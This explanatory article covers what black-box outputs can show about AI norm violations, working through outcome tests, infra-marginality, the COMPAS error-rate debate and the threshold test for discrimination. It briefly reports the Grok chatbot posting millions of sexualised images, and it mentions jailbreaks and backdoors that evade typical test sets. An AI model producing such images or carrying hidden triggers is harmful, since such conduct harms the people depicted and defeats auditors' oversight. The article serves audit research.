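# What a black-box model's outputs can and cannot show about norm violations

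## What does it mean to find a norm violation from outputs alone?

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system meets a stated requirement. The requirement may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the developer's own promises. A norm, in this setting, is any rule that a system can follow or break, such as "never print a customer's card number" or "apply one standard to every loan applicant". Auditors from outside the company that built the system often cannot look at its code or its training data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that audits of the leading systems had relied mainly on sending queries and reading the answers. A few evaluators now work inside AI companies with much deeper access, but the larger body of independent auditors still has to manage with little, as Goyal, Cen and Ho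 (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Economists and statisticians studied a version of this problem in people long before it arose for models. Researchers cannot observe the standard that loan officers or police officers apply, so they have to infer it from the officers' decisions and the results.

### What the auditor sees

A system is a black box when an observer can see its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, formalize this as a model M that receives an input i_t at each step t and produces an output o_t = M(h_t), where the history h_t contains all the earlier inputs and outputs, plus the current input. A chatbot that gets the same question in two different conversations is responding to two different histories, so different answers are not necessarily inconsistent. Language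 models also tend to pick their words partly at random. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, account for this by treating the model as a function from an input to a probability distribution over outputs, so each answer an auditor collects is one draw from that distribution.

An output-only audit uses what the system produces, and perhaps the inputs, but not the internals, the training data or the development records. An output is what the system produces or decides, as distinct from an outcome, which is what later turns out to be true. When a bank's model approves a loan, the approval is the output and the borrower's repayment two years later is the outcome. When a chatbot forecasts rain with 90% confidence, the outcome is whether it rains.

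Evidence about a black box comes in levels. For a model that decides loan applications they run as follows:

1. A tally of outputs: the auditor knows that the model approved 6,000 applications and rejected 4,000.
2. Inputs with outputs: the auditor has each application next to its decision and can compare approval rates between groups.
3. Later outcomes: the auditor also learns which borrowers repaid.
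4. Inputs that the auditor chooses: the auditor writes applications, submits them and reads the decisions.
5. Internals and records: the auditor can inspect the trained network, its training data or the developer's documents.

The levels are only roughly ordered. For instance, level four does not include level three, because an invented applicant never takes out or repays a loan.

Outputs alone can be strong evidence of a norm violation. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied images that the chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X. It classed 12,995 of a sample of 20,000 as sexualised, about 65%, and scaled that up to roughly three million of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women and gave a more cautious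 figure of at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million. Either count is enough to establish that Grok produced such images in bulk. But an auditor would also need the requests, which is level two, to work out how many similar requests Grok refused or how often it sexualised a photo when the user had asked for something innocent.

The classic test for a double standard, the outcome test, needs level three. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how often decisions succeed in each group, where earlier researchers had compared how often decision-makers said yes. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally qualified minority applicants. An auditor who has only the model's outputs cannot run this test, because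 the outputs don't show whether borrowers later repaid.

Some current fairness rules have the same requirement. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies one rule without it, statistical parity, and one with it, equal opportunity. Statistical parity compares the rate of favourable decisions in two groups, so the auditor needs only decisions and group membership. Equal opportunity compares that rate among people who truly qualify, so somebody must first establish who they are. In the paper's experiments, this information comes from a labelled pool of past cases. A lender has no such labels for the people it turned away.

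### Four kinds of norm

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on what would break the norm. A single output can break some norms. Others concern how outputs compare, the reason for an output, or behaviour in every context, including untested ones.

A rule such as "never print a customer's card number" is easy to check because once the model has printed one, nothing it prints afterwards undoes the breach. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe the general case, in which an observer can detect the "bad thing" in finite time and no later event remedies it. Many business rules have this form. Alamdari and colleagues give the examples of shipping a product before payment is confirmed and processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. An auditor can check for either by reading one record of inputs and outputs from start to finish. But the auditor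 usually also needs outside information. For example, a sixteen-digit string could be a customer's real card number or an invented one, and the auditor needs the customer list to tell which.

Outputs can prove that a model violates a norm, but they can't prove that it never does unless the auditor tests every possible input. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 prompts and no card number appears. A second model could answer those prompts identically and still print a card number in reply to a prompt the auditor never sent. Both models would produce the same test record, even though the second breaks the norm. The same problem would remain after ten million prompts. A clean record can put an upper limit on how often violations occur, given assumptions about how the auditor chose the prompts, but that limit will be above zero.

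Cen and Alur find a related asymmetry in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant". A significance test presumes one hypothesis and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, the test can reject compliance but can never confirm it. Cen and Alur suggest that regulators could instead presume a violation and leave the developer to produce evidence against it. That seems workable for a norm with a tolerance, such as "selection rates may differ by at most five points". It doesn't work for a norm that a tool must never violate, because no sample can rule out a violation somewhere.

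*From Process to Evidence* (2026), an article on legal AI tools, treats failure rates from black-box tests as lower bounds, because testers can confirm only the failures that show in the output. This is right when the test questions are representative, but an auditor who picks trick questions can easily measure a higher failure rate than ordinary lawyers would see.

A few norms reverse this asymmetry. Alamdari and colleagues mention the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. A payment shows that the company complied for that invoice, but an invoice still unpaid at the end of the log doesn't show a violation, because the company may still pay it. If the rule includes a deadline, a single record can show that the company broke it.

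Finding a breach of "treat like cases alike" requires comparing outputs. Say a model rejects a nurse who earns £32,000 and wants to borrow £10,000. The rejection is a breach only if the model approves a similar applicant, so we need to see another output. This norm is an example of what Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty. They model a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property sorts single runs into allowed and forbidden, and a system has the property if all its runs are allowed. A hyperproperty sorts whole sets of runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on what else the system could have done.

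Their example is a system that holds a secret bit, 0 or 1. One version may print 0, 1 or the secret, with no fixed rule for which. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on it. Another version always prints the secret. The harmless version could also have produced any single output of the leaky version, so an auditor who looks at outputs one at a time will never be able to tell them apart.

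Two runs are enough to refute some hyperproperties, so *CertiFair* (2022), a framework for certifying the fairness of neural networks, searches for pairs of inputs. Cen and Alur write the norm as D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L·d(x, x′), which means that the distance between two outputs may be at most L times the distance between the two inputs. One pair that violates the inequality proves a breach, at least if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Someone still has to choose d, which amounts to deciding which cases are alike, and the outputs don't help with that choice.

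One advantage of comparison is that the auditor does not need to know the right answer in either case. Software testers call the difficulty of knowing the correct output the oracle problem. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) avoids this problem by changing a prompt in a controlled way and checking whether the answers stay consistent. If two comparable applicants get different decisions, the auditor can report a breach without saying which decision was wrong.

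Finding a violation of a norm about averages takes more than a pair of outputs. Goyal and colleagues note that a single query is not enough to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on mean response time over all runs. No finite set of runs can strictly prove a violation, because enough fast runs later would bring the mean back under the limit. The same is true of approval rates over an open-ended stream of applicants, so the auditor has to rely on statistical evidence. That evidence is weakest when the true gap is close to the permitted one. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of such models often could not be decided within a realistic number of queries.

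"Do not use race" is a norm about the reason for an output. Imagine a town where everyone of one race lives north of the river and everyone of another lives south of it. A model that relies on race and a model that relies on address could make identical decisions about every resident, though only the first uses race. An auditor could not tell the two models apart from a log of real residents, but might be able to by testing invented residents whose race does not match their address. Researchers who run black-box tests are often careful to separate behaviour from its causes. For example, *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) states that its questions characterise observed behaviour and do not address the causes. The developer's intentions are even further removed from the outputs, and Cen and Alur list them among the blind spots of black-box audits.

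The last kind of norm is "never do this anywhere". An auditor can search all of last month's outputs for card numbers, because the log is finite. But as a rule about the model, the same norm covers every prompt that anyone might send. Cen and Alur express norms like this as a limit on the maximum loss over a set of inputs, where "loss" measures how harmful an output is. This maximum is hard to estimate from samples because a single untested input could determine it. The inputs that matter may also be unusual. Casper and colleagues observe that typical test sets miss jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour).

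### Thresholds, risk distributions and identification

"Apply one standard to everyone" is a comparison norm, but checking it means comparing standards, which don't appear in any output. Economists and statisticians define a standard as a threshold, the level of estimated probability at which a decision-maker acts. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), a lender uses the available information X to estimate the probability of repayment, R = Pr(Y = 1 | X), and approves the loan if R is at least t. If the lender sets t at 50% for one group and 60% for another, it has a double standard, because an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying gets the loan only if they belong to the first group. A police search is a burden rather than a benefit, so the group with the lower threshold is the one that faces discrimination, as in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting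 Discrimination* (2017).

A risk distribution describes how the probability of an outcome varies across the members of a group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains how this distribution and a threshold together determine the figures an auditor might observe. Suppose that, of ten loan applicants, four have an 80% chance of repaying, two have a 60% chance and four have a 30% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the lender approves six of the ten, a decision rate of 60%. The expected success rate is the average probability of repayment among those six, (4 × 80% + 2 × 60%) / 6, or about 73%.

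The auditor has to infer the threshold from the rates, and whether that is possible is a question of identification. Data identify a quantity when different values of it would always produce different observable data. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, asks roughly whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population that the data come from. A lack of identification is a separate problem from having too few cases, because it remains even with infinitely many observations. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, trace this distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who drew it in 1949.

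Missing outcomes are a simple case. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of the 600 repay. The share of all 1,000 who would have repaid could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 94%, if all of them would have. Every figure in that range fits the data equally well, and a million more applicants with the same pattern would not narrow it. Only an assumption about the rejected applicants, or some way of seeing what they would have done, can do that.

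Thresholds can fail in the same way. Among the ten applicants above, thresholds of 35% and 60% lead to the same six approvals, so even an auditor who knew everyone's probability of repaying could not tell from the decisions which threshold was used. Real groups have a finer spread of risks, which narrows the range of thresholds that fit the decisions. But real auditors do not see the risks, and average success rates depend partly on cases far from the threshold, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with exactly the same search rates and success rates for two groups of drivers, but the first group faces the lower threshold in one situation and the second group does in the other.

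## Why do unequal rates not prove unequal standards?

Suppose a bank approves 70% of its white applicants and 50% of its Black applicants. Most people would suspect a double standard. This comparison of decision rates is called the benchmark test, and Gaebler and Goel note that researchers have used it in nearly every field where discrimination is studied.

### Benchmark tests and missing information

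The bank may still have a single standard. If a smaller share of its Black applicants are likely to repay, their approval rate would be lower even with one threshold for everyone. Researchers try to account for this by comparing applicants with similar incomes, credit scores and savings. That works only if the comparison covers everything relevant that the lender knew.

Suppose a lender rejects anyone who has missed a payment and approves everyone else. An auditor knows every applicant's income but has no record of missed payments. Among applicants who earn £30,000, 10% of group A and 30% of group B have missed one. The auditor sees approval rates of 90% for group A and 70% for group B at that income, and may well report a 20-point penalty for belonging to group B, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, and a bigger sample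 doesn't fix it.

Researchers who study police stops have trouble even choosing a benchmark. To find out whether officers stop too many Black drivers, they need to know the racial mix of the drivers officers could have stopped. Simoiu and colleagues list some of the populations researchers have used instead, including local residents, licensed drivers and people the police have arrested. None of these matches the people on the road. Some researchers have turned to drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes, on the theory that careless drivers hit other people more or less at random. Others have looked at stops made at night, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race.

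Adding controls can also make a benchmark test worse. Gaebler and Goel imagine officers who search people on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods where many residents belong to racial minorities, but who treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An auditor who controls for neighbourhood will find no disparity, even though officers search minority residents overall on weaker evidence. This error is called included-variable bias. To avoid both kinds of bias, the auditor has to decide which differences between the groups are legitimate reasons for different treatment, and cannot determine this from the decision data alone.

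### Becker's outcome test

Gary Becker set out the economics behind the outcome test in his 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. He treated prejudice as a taste that people pay to indulge. An employer who dislikes a group will turn down a profitable hire to avoid working with one of its members, and the lost profit is a measure of the discrimination.

In *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) applied the idea to mortgages. Several studies had compared rejection rates for minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit backgrounds, and typically found that banks rejected Black applicants too often. Becker argued that this was the wrong procedure, and that researchers should instead check whether loans to minorities are more profitable than loans to white borrowers, taking into account defaults, interest rates and so on. A bank that discriminates will accept marginally profitable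 white applicants but reject equally profitable Black ones, so it should earn more on the loans it does make to Black borrowers.

With this test, the auditor no longer needs to know what information the lender used, such as missed payments, job history or an impression from an interview. The lender's decisions already reflect that information, so the auditor only needs to see how the approved loans turned out. The same reasoning applies to police searches, where success means finding contraband such as drugs or weapons. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

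But the argument has a gap. Becker reasoned about the marginal applicant, whom the bank only just accepts, whereas repayment records cover all accepted borrowers, most of whom were probably far from the margin.

### The mortgage-default dispute

This gap became the subject of a public argument in the 1990s. *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* (Berkovec, Canner and colleagues, 1996) examined nearly 220,000 American home loans made from 1987 to 1989. All were insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for relatively risky borrowers. If lenders had held Black applicants to a higher standard, Black borrowers should have defaulted less often than white borrowers, but they defaulted more often. Of the loans made in 1987, 9.0% of those to Black borrowers had ended in default by early 1993, compared with 4.3% of those to white borrowers. A difference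 of about two percentage points remained after controls for income, loan size, neighbourhood and many other characteristics. The paper concluded that the results were evidence against substantial bias in mortgage lending, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the finding as a challenge to claims of bias.

Berkovec and colleagues knew that average and marginal borrowers differ, and they used controls to address this. They assumed that, among borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, whatever else the lender could see was distributed the same way for every race. If so, holding Black applicants to a stricter standard would exclude the riskiest of them at every level of recorded quality, and those who got loans would default less often than similar white borrowers.

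But this assumption brings back the omitted variables that the outcome test was meant to avoid. The FHA data contained no credit histories. If Black borrowers had worse histories on average, they would default more often even under a single threshold. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that the omission had inflated the effect of being Black by up to 40%, which was not enough to reverse it. They also pointed out in a note that missing information probably biases the two kinds of study in opposite directions. If minority applicants are riskier in ways the researcher can't see, a study of rejections will tend to find discrimination and a study of defaults will tend to miss it. A lender with one threshold could therefore produce both results that economists were arguing about.

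*Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination* (Quigley, 1996) illustrates the underlying objection with a lender that approves everyone whose creditworthiness is above some level C. The average creditworthiness of approved borrowers, C*, is higher. Discrimination is a difference in C between groups, while default rates reflect C*. If white applicants are more creditworthy on average, C* can be higher for them even when C is the same for everyone. Quigley concluded that higher default rates among Black borrowers were consistent with equal standards, higher standards for Black borrowers, or higher standards for white borrowers. He believed that lenders and sellers discriminated, but based this on other evidence, including audits that compared how brokers treated similar Black and white customers.

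In *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination* (1996), Galster agreed that loan performance could not clearly indicate either the presence or the absence of discrimination. Berkovec and colleagues maintained in their reply, *Response to Critiques of “Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance”* (1996), that such concerns did not make loan-performance data useless. Quigley's point seems decisive against comparing raw default rates. The adjusted comparison could in principle still work, but only if the borrowers' unrecorded qualities were distributed alike across groups, and no one could confirm that from the loan data.

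In *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, Ayres (2002) extended the discussion to police searches and gave what Simoiu and colleagues describe as the first detailed account of infra-marginality. He also described the problem of subgroup validity, which arises when a trait predicts the outcome in one group but not in another. For example, nervousness might indicate contraband in white drivers but not in Black drivers, who may have other reasons to be nervous around police. An officer who searches every nervous driver, regardless of race, would then find less contraband on the Black drivers, and an outcome test could wrongly indicate bias. An outcome test can also miss officers who use race itself to estimate risk, because their searches may succeed equally often in every group. Ayres still thought outcome tests could provide credible evidence of racial profiling, particularly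 alongside other evidence that a police practice burdens minorities without justification.

### One threshold, two success rates

Simoiu and colleagues illustrate infra-marginality with two easily distinguishable types of driver in each group. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They therefore search only the white drivers with a 75% chance and the Black drivers with a 50% chance, so searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. An auditor who relied on the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the officers applied a double standard.

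No driver in the example has a probability near 10%, so we can infer very little about the threshold from the success rates. Officers would search exactly the same people if they discriminated against Black drivers by requiring a 60% chance for white drivers and only 10% for Black drivers, or if they discriminated against white drivers by requiring 5% for white drivers and 40% for Black drivers.

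Equal success rates can also hide a double standard. For example, half the drivers in group A might have a 30% chance of carrying contraband and the other half a 70% chance. If officers search anyone in this group above 20%, they search everyone, and half the searches succeed. In group B, half the drivers might have a 30% chance and the other half a 50% chance. If the threshold for this group is 40%, officers search only the drivers at 50%, and again half the searches succeed. The outcome test detects no difference, even though officers search drivers with a 30% chance in group A but not in group B.

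The same problem can arise with less oddly shaped groups. Gaebler and Goel draw two smooth risk distributions of similar width for loan applicants, with one group somewhat more likely to repay on average. The bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Approved borrowers repay 71% of the time in the safer group and 64% of the time in the other, because the safer group has more people well above the line. The safer group also has the higher approval rate in this example, so the two tests at least disagree, which warns the auditor that they may be misleading.

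### The same rates from opposite double standards

Simoiu and colleagues' two situations with identical rates are a harder case, because in one of them the benchmark test and the outcome test give the same wrong answer. The drivers belong to a red group and a blue group. Each group's risks follow a beta distribution, a type of curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. The average is α/(α + β), and for a given average the curve gets narrower as α + β grows. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, calculated from α and β.

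| | Situation A, red | Situation A, blue | Situation B, red | Situation B, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | 10.2 and 18.8 | 10.3 and 16.2 | 10.8 and 19.8 | 2.1 and 4.1 |
| Average chance of carrying contraband | 35% | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| Spread, in percentage points | 8.7 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 17.6 |
| Search threshold | 30% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Search rate | 71% | 64% | 71% | 64% |
| Success rate | 39% | 44% | 39% | 44% |

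In both situations, officers search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often. Red drivers face the lower search threshold in situation A (30%, compared with 35% for blue drivers), but blue drivers face the lower threshold in situation B (25%). An auditor who saw only the search and find rates would naturally conclude that red drivers face the lower threshold in both situations, which is true only in situation A.

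The reversal in situation B happens because the blue group's spread is about twice as wide as the red group's. The wider spread makes it easier for officers to tell guilty and innocent blue drivers apart. About a quarter of blue drivers have less than a 20% chance of carrying contraband, compared with about 3% of red drivers. Officers don't search these low-risk blue drivers even with a threshold of 25%, which keeps the blue search rate down. Roughly 9% of blue drivers have more than a 60% chance, while almost no red drivers do. These high-risk drivers raise the average success rate of blue searches enough to outweigh the extra searches of people between 25% and 30%. The wide distribution therefore produces the low search rate and high success rate that an auditor would expect from a strict threshold.

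Simoiu and colleagues argue that situation B is realistic. If innocent members of a minority expect the police to discriminate against them, they may act as nervously as guilty people do, which makes the two harder to tell apart and narrows the group's distribution. One group might also be better at hiding contraband. An auditor who has only search rates and success rates can't rule out either possibility, and so can't determine the thresholds. To do that, researchers have to add assumptions about the distributions or find cases close to the thresholds.

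The problem probably affects real studies too. Gaebler and Goel applied the standard outcome test to 2.8 million stops that 56 Californian police agencies made in 2022. In about a third of the agencies, searches of white people succeeded less often than searches of Black people, so the test pointed to discrimination against white people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given the many earlier studies that found discrimination against minorities, and they blame the test. Their conclusion depends on those studies, since nobody observed the officers' true thresholds. But anyone who trusts the test when it finds bias against Black drivers would also have to trust its results for that third of agencies.

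### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

A success rate is calculated among people who received a particular decision, such as the share of searched drivers who had contraband. An error rate is calculated among people with a particular outcome. For a tool that predicts reoffending, the false-positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but were labelled high-risk, and the false-negative rate is the share of people who do reoffend but were labelled low-risk. Many people find comparisons of error rates more convincing than comparisons of success rates, but both have the same defect.

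The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a comparison of scores from Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did in the two years after they were scored. The following figures come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

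| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a score of 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Among those who did, white defendants were more likely to have a low one. But the success rate from an outcome test, shown in the last row, is nearly the same for both groups, so a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

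Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that this pattern is hard to avoid. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high scores are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal false-positive rates or unequal false-negative rates. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high scorers who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the incorrect flags by the share of the group that does not reoffend gives

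FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose COMPAS had been equally reliable for both groups, with a PPV of 60% and a false-negative rate of 40% for each. Given the reoffending rates in the table, the false-positive rate would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

The formula doesn't include a threshold, but *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, by Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, connects the two with an example. A judge sees two groups of 100 defendants and knows whether each defendant has a 10% or a 40% chance of breaking the terms of release. The safer group has 30 defendants at 40%, and the riskier group has 40. The judge detains everyone at 40% and releases everyone at 10%, applying the same standard to both groups. Of the 81 people in the safer group who would have complied, the judge detains 18, or 22%. In the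 riskier group, the judge detains 24 of 78, or 31%. The judge also releases 37% of the would-be violators in the safer group but only 27% in the riskier group. This is the same pattern as in the COMPAS table. To even out the rates, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones.

A false-positive rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) mentions that police could lower it by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then classes as low-risk. If police arrested 50 more people with a 10% risk from the judge's riskier group, the judge would release them all, and 45 of them would comply. The judge would still detain the same 40 people, but the group's false-positive rate would drop from 31% to about 20%, below the safer group's 22%.

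None of this shows that COMPAS is unbiased. ProPublica used the same cut-off score for everyone, so the gap in error rates can't come from different cut-offs, but it could still come partly from flaws in the scores or the data. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* warns that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially a minor one. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% may therefore reflect policing. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's dataset also mistakenly includes too many reoffenders, which raises the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This mistake also distorts the measured reliability of high scores, but it hardly affects the two error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

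### The case for comparing error rates

Some researchers still defend comparing error rates, usually because the errors harm people. *With Malice Towards None* (2019), a paper on measuring uncertainty in predictions, treats the false-negative rate as the chance that a deserving person misses an opportunity. It considers this rate obviously critical for decisions like parole, since nobody should lose their freedom needlessly. Of the people who would have complied, the judge in the example detains 31% in the riskier group and 22% in the safer group. The groups therefore suffer different rates of undeserved detention, whatever the judge's threshold was. But the paper also points out that where a disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jewish infants than among others, an accurate test will probably catch a larger share of the cases in that group, and forcing the rates to match would make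 the predictions worse.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents a more theoretical defence, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of equality of opportunity. On this view, equally deserving people should have the same prospects, whatever their group. The guide repeats a proof that, for yes-or-no predictions, this amounts to equal true-positive and false-positive rates. The proof depends on the questionable assumption that what people deserve is given by their true outcome, such as whether they go on to repay. Two applicants might each have a 60% chance of repaying when they apply, and one of them might later lose a job and default. It is hard to see why that applicant deserved the loan any less.

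*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) challenges the use of false-positive rates with what it calls the no-preference argument. If a higher false-positive rate were unfair to a group, its members should have some reason to prefer being in the other group. In the paper's example, two sections have different false-positive rates even though everyone faces a 20% chance of error, so nobody would change their chance by moving to the other section. Likewise, the judge releases a defendant with a 10% risk and keeps one with a 40% risk in jail, whichever group they belong to.

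The argument works well when the decision-maker has equally good information about both groups, but it is weaker when the information is inadequate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank could estimate risk correctly on average in every neighbourhood and apply the same threshold to all of them, yet still reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in areas with many defaults. Those applicants would have reason to complain. Comparing error rates might reveal the harm if the auditor knew which rejected applicants would have repaid, but error rates alone would not show whether the bank had ignored useful information or the groups just had different risks.

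A more modest view is that unequal error rates are a reason to investigate further. Grossman and colleagues attribute it to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who thinks such a gap suggests unfairness, particularly when the group it harms has a history of disadvantage. They also discuss a bolder proposal by Arnold and colleagues, who combine the gaps in two such rates into a single measure of disparate impact, the legal term for an unjustified adverse effect that need not be intentional. For the judge with one threshold, the measure is about 0.1, which would count as a disparate impact on the riskier group. Grossman and colleagues reject both uses. They argue that most people understand that a gap in detention rates could have an innocent explanation, but few without statistical training would realise that the same is true of a gap in error rates. Where heavy policing may have distorted a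 group's recorded risks, they would prefer that researchers study those risks directly.

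## Can the standard itself be recovered from decisions and outcomes?

Search rates and success rates depend on both the threshold and the risk distribution, so an auditor needs more than these rates to recover the threshold. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried adding a theory of how drivers behave, comparisons between officers, statistical models and, most recently, a fairly mild assumption about how two groups' risks compare.

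### Drivers who respond to the police

In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) tried to defend Becker's outcome test by arguing that drivers react to the police. Suppose a search is worth an officer's time only if the chance of finding drugs is at least 30%. If more than 30% of some type of driver carried drugs, officers would search every driver of that type, and carrying drugs would no longer be worth the risk. If fewer than 30% did, officers would stop searching them, and more of them would start carrying. The situation is stable only when exactly 30% carry drugs. This holds for every type of driver that officers search, so the success rate of searches equals the 30% threshold. Infra-marginality can't arise, because no searched driver's risk is far from the threshold.

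The paper applied this reasoning to 1,582 searches in Maryland, where 63% of the searched drivers were Black. Officers found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers and 32% of the white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the gap in search rates was consistent with unprejudiced officers trying to find as many drugs as possible. But searches of Hispanic drivers succeeded only 11% of the time, which by the same logic means officers searched them on much weaker evidence.

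The conclusion depends heavily on the theory. Simoiu and colleagues cite Engel and Tillyer's objection that the theory requires drivers and officers to act rationally and every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. Data from North Carolina also fit the theory badly. Searches there succeeded 29% of the time overall, but 52% when officers had seen something that looked like contraband. Some of that gap probably comes from routine searches after arrests, but it's hard to believe that all the searched drivers were equally risky.

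In *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, Persico and Todd extended the model to officers with different prejudices and search costs, and to drivers who can change their appearance or behaviour to avoid attention. They found no sign of racial bias in police searches in Wichita, Kansas. The extended model still assumes that drivers and officers have adjusted to each other.

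### Comparing officers with each other

Anwar and Fang (2006) compared officers of different races. An unprejudiced officer has one threshold for all drivers. White officers might have a lower threshold than Black officers, perhaps because they mind searching less, but then they should search a larger share of both Black and white drivers. But suppose white officers search 6% of Black drivers and 4% of white drivers, while Black officers search 4% of Black drivers and 6% of white drivers. If both groups of officers stop similar drivers and see the same evidence, at least one group must use different thresholds for Black and white drivers. Anwar and Fang apply a similar test to success rates.

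This test can't show which officers are biased, and it misses any bias they share. If every officer searches Black drivers when the chance of contraband reaches 10% and white drivers when it reaches 20%, the rankings agree and the test detects nothing. An auditor who suspects a whole police department of bias would therefore learn little from it. The test also requires each officer's race, which many databases omit.

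*An Absolute Test of Racial Prejudice* (2022) uses differences between officers to test for bias they may share. For drivers of one race, each officer's searches and successful searches give a point on a curve. The curve flattens as officers search more people, because they search the most suspicious drivers first. The slope at an officer's point is the chance that one more search would succeed, which is that officer's threshold for searching. If the slope differs between Black and white drivers, the officer has a double standard, even if every colleague has the same one. But the auditor needs records for each officer, and the officers have to be on the same curve for each race.

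### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues took a more direct approach and estimated the thresholds and the risk distributions together. Their threshold test uses four facts about each traffic stop: the driver's race, the officer's department, whether the officer searched, and whether the search found contraband. It assumes that every stop works as follows:

1. The officer weighs up everything visible, such as the driver's age and nervousness, and arrives at a probability p that the driver has contraband. This probability is the signal. The model treats it as a random draw from a beta distribution for drivers of that race in that department.
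2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the department's threshold for that race.
3. If there is a search, it finds contraband with probability p.

The auditor doesn't need to know what the officer saw, because the spread of the distribution accounts for all of it. Each pair of threshold and distribution implies a search rate and a success rate, and the computer looks for the pairs that would produce the recorded rates.

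There are too many unknowns to do this separately for each group. Every combination of race and department has three: the threshold, the average risk φ, and a number λ that narrows the distribution as it increases. (In the earlier notation, φ is α/(α + β) and λ is α + β.) The data contain only two numbers per combination, a search rate and a success rate. With four races and 100 departments, the auditor would have to estimate 1,200 unknowns from 800 rates.

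To reduce the number of unknowns, the model builds each risk distribution from a term for race r and a term for department d:

φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d) and λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so adding terms on this scale multiplies the odds. Suppose that in the largest department, 20% of stopped white drivers and 25% of stopped Black drivers have contraband. Their odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 3, so the odds are a third higher for Black drivers. Under the model, the odds must also be a third higher for Black drivers in every other department. If 10% of white drivers stopped in a small town have contraband, then about 13% of Black drivers stopped there must have it. The same kind of rule applies to λ.

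Setting the largest department's terms to zero leaves 206 numbers to describe all 400 risk distributions. The 400 thresholds can still vary freely, so there are 606 unknowns, fewer than the 800 rates.

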